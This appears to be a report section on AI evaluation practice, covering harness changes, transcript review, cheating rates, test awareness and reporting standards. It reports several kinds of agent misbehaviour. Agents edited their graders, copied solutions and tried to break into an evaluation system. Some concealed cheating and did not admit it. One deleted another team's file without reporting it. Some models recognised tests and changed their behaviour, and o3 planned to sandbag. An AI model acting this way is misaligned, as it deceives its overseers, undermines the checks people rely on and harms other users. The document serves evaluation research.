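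METR has shown how much results can change when an evaluator changes its own test. In January 2026, it revised its tasks and switched from Vivaria, software it had built, to Inspect. To isolate the effect of the software, METR compared five models on the old tasks.

| Model | 50% horizon in Vivaria | 50% horizon in Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
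| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

The changes went in both directions. METR then compared the scores task by task, which removes differences in difficulty, and found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. It suspects that these two models were sensitive to the prompts and scaffold. On the new tasks, the three models METR tested in both systems scored almost the same in each.

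The new tasks had a larger effect, shortening the estimated doubling time of horizons for models since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR notes that its new estimates mostly fall within the old confidence intervals, but this is a weak check because those intervals show how much an estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks, and the old and new sets largely overlap. METR re-estimated horizons for only 14 of its 33 models, so the 2025 horizons for DeepSeek's and Qwen's models are not strictly comparable with the newer figures for closed models.

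### Reading the transcripts

A score can be precise and repeatable but still wrong if the model cheated or the grader made the same mistake every time. To find such errors, evaluators read transcripts, which record what the model wrote, which tools it used and what those tools returned.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which reading the transcripts changed how a score should be interpreted. In some cases, agents had looked up solutions to hacking challenges in blog posts, copied bug fixes from a project's version history, or edited the code that graded them. In others, grading errors made models look worse than they were. A scoring bug in METR's tasks lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's result by 16%, and CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, underestimated Claude Opus 4.5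 by 17% because it accepted too narrow a range of answers.

Kirgis and colleagues also examined the airline part of τ-Bench, where an agent serves simulated customers. They counted a task only if the agent succeeded in all five attempts. By this measure, the benchmark had understated the best agents' performance by nearly 50% because some tasks were faulty or ambiguous.

SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing benchmark, has faults that both raise and lower scores. In February 2026 OpenAI concluded that it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowers them. Kirgis and colleagues also cite a finding that project maintainers would reject half of the passing solutions. Differences of a few points on this benchmark are therefore poor evidence that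 one model is the better programmer.

### How often models cheat

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as achieving a task's goal through a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or breaks its rules. Every model in the study tried to cheat on hacking tasks at least some of the time. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. More capable models did not consistently cheat more, so AISI suggests that training details matter a lot.

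In one case, AISI accidentally set up a task that no model could solve. The model being tested wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

Asking models whether they cheated does not work well. They often did not admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also unreliable, because they often cheated without mentioning it there.

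AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and has used a language model as a monitor to measure cheating across many runs. If a model cheats in 50 of 1,000 runs, a monitor that catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of the honest runs will flag 45 cheating runs and 19 honest ones, so about 30% of its flags will be wrong. A person can then read 64 transcripts instead of 1,000, but should also read a sample of the unflagged ones to estimate how much cheating the monitor misses. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) advises evaluators to decide what they are looking for before they start.

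Gray Swan, a security start-up, published cheating rates for 20 models in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one example, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Gray Swan's definition of cheating therefore covers careless or unauthorised shortcuts as well as attempts to fool a grader, and its rates are not comparable with AISI's.

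GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, compared with 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. Two closed models, Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%), did even worse.

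An average over 25 scenarios may not show whether a model cheats occasionally everywhere or always in one kind of situation, which someone deploying it would want to know. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, about the same as Fable 5.2.

If graders miss cheating, models that cheat more get an unfair advantage. Suppose a model honestly solves 40% of tasks and cheats on a fifth of the rest, and graders miss half of that cheating. The model will score 46%. If the open-weight models in a comparison cheat more than the closed ones, undetected cheating would make them seem closer to the leading models than they are.

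### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, put models in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or their continued operation. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Kimi K2.6 recognised the test and adjusted its responses 60% of the time, GLM-5.1 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17%. All three are open-weight models. The rate was nearly 80% for the closed Claude Opus 4.5, so this is not mainly a problem with open-weight models.

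DeepSeek's low rate is less reassuring than it looks. V4 Pro's written reasoning identified the scenarios as fictional tests, but its behaviour did not consistently reflect this, which Neo Research attributes to weaker reasoning. The scenarios were also unusually dramatic. A model that recognises them may not notice anything odd about an ordinary coding task, and would have less reason to change its behaviour even if it did.

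In capability tests, the main worry is deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging. Kirgis and colleagues quote reasoning in which OpenAI's closed model o3 planned to answer physics questions wrongly because a good result would bring a penalty. In another case, o3 considered underperforming but answered honestly. Evaluators could not detect this second case from the score, because the answers were the same as those of a model that never considered underperforming.

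Access to the weights gives evaluators more ways to investigate. They can read all of the model's written reasoning, whereas AISI lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. They can look for internal activity that appears when the model recognises a test, suppress it, and see whether the answers change. They can also train the model briefly on correct answers to similar tasks. If this raises its score far more than it does for comparable models, the model may already have had the skill. None of these methods is conclusive, because written reasoning can omit the real reasons for an answer, suppressing activity can damage other abilities, and training can teach a skill the model lacked.

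Open weights let evaluators train a model further before testing it, for example to remove its refusals, but evaluators do not always do this. CAISI left the trained refusals in place when it tested GLM-5.2. Meta did no such training when it tested Code World Model because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, though it intends to explore such training in future. That assumption is doubtful for an open-weight model, since one expert can share a modified copy with everyone else.

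### What evaluators publish

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is among the more informative. It describes each benchmark and how CAISI scored it, and gives the precision of the weights, the scaffold, the token budgets, the state of the safeguards and standard errors. But it does not state how many attempts CAISI made at each task, or give the temperature and output limit, except that they were those recommended by the developer, Z.ai. Anyone repeating the tests would have to look up these recommendations, which may change.

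UK AISI is clearer about attempts and budgets. For its short hacking tests, it reports the number of tasks, the token limit and the number of attempts at each task (five). Epoch AI publishes the data, standard errors and test statistics behind its GPQA-Diamond comparison, so readers can redo the analysis.

Reporting varies most among developers. Meta gives the system prompt, temperature, output limit and reasoning level for all four models in its report. It also says that its confidence intervals for biology and chemistry combine variation between questions with variation between runs. For hacking, Meta reports pass@10, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in ten attempts. This is not comparable with an ordinary success rate, because a model with a 10% chance on every attempt at every task would score 65%. Code World Model solved 10 of 40 challenges, or 25%. Meta gives no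 interval for this score, but the 95% Wilson interval is 14–40%, which includes the scores of the other three models.

Scores on the same benchmark can even cover different tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI long reported results for 477 of the 500 tasks, CAISI used 489, and Anthropic has used all 500 for its more recent models. A model that scored 80% on OpenAI's 477 tasks would score 76.3% on the full 500 if it solved none of the other 23. Anthropic has also averaged scores over five attempts for some models and 25 for others.

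Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of published results lacked at least one piece of information needed to repeat the test. The output limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark scored by both the developer and an outsider, the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers' entries contained none. The developers' figure may partly reflect how the database collects results, because Meta and Moonshot, for example, publish such settings in their own documents.

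### Reporting guidance

In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance for automated benchmark tests, and invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results, according to CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

Nine countries and the European Union also work together on testing methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to keep complete transcripts, record the provider and the exact version of the code, and compare early results with the developer's in case the host is serving a damaged copy. It also advises them to report when a model mentions that it may be in a test, but not to treat the lack of such a mention as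 proof that the model hasn't noticed.

The same guidance suggests tuning prompts on 70–80% of a benchmark's questions and keeping 20–30% for the final score. This suits large benchmarks better than small ones, since it would leave only 8 to 12 ExploitBench tasks for the final score. The guidance does not cover tests of agents, safeguards or behavioural tendencies, which need additional methods. More detail would help most for agent tests. Reuel and colleagues found no agent benchmark result that included both the evaluation plan and the limits on the agent.

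ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from a Canadian government department, asks every evaluator to state the purpose of the test, the method, the model's settings, the limits of the result and any conflict of interest. For an open-weight model, a report that others can rely on should state at least:

- the exact model version, the precision of its weights, and who hosted it and when
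- the system prompt, chat template, sampling settings, reasoning effort and output limit
- the scaffold, the tools and the budget, including how the evaluator counted tokens
- the number of tasks, their source, and any that the evaluator left out
- the number of attempts per task and the rule for combining them
- the grader, and how often people agreed with it when they checked
- a confidence interval, and whether it covers variation between runs, between tasks or both
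- how refusals, server errors and cheating affected the score
- which safeguards were on, and any attempt to get around them
- the evaluator's financial and other ties to the developer or its competitors

Most of these items can be reported in one line each. Checking the grader and reading transcripts for cheating take more work, so a small team might do both on a random sample and report the sample's size.

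### Secret questions and public checks

Evaluators can disclose all of this without publishing the questions. Keeping the questions secret protects a test from contamination and, for some hacking and weapons tests, keeps dangerous information from spreading. But it also prevents outsiders from finding broken tasks or unfair graders, and the faults in SWE-bench Verified show how useful outside inspection can be. Because Gray Swan keeps its test items private, readers cannot judge for themselves whether a particular action counts as cheating.

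ISED recommends publishing part of a benchmark and holding back a large share. A model that does much better on the public part may have trained on it. This check requires the two parts to be equally difficult and to contain many questions. With 200 questions in each part, the difference between scores of 70% and 60% would be only about 2.1 standard errors, which is barely enough to distinguish it from chance.

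For questions too dangerous to publish, ISED suggests that evaluators describe how they wrote and checked them, give invented examples, and share the full set with trusted institutions. A public body can also hold the questions and run the tests for everyone. NIST began such a programme in the summer of 2026 (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). It starts with image analysis, so it does not yet help with most language and agent tests for comparing open-weight models.

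If questions are not dangerous, evaluators can also keep them secret while the test is in use and publish them, with the transcripts, when a newer test replaces it. This works especially well for open-weight models, because anyone with a copy can run the same weights on the same questions and check the original score. Closed models in the comparison may have been withdrawn by then.
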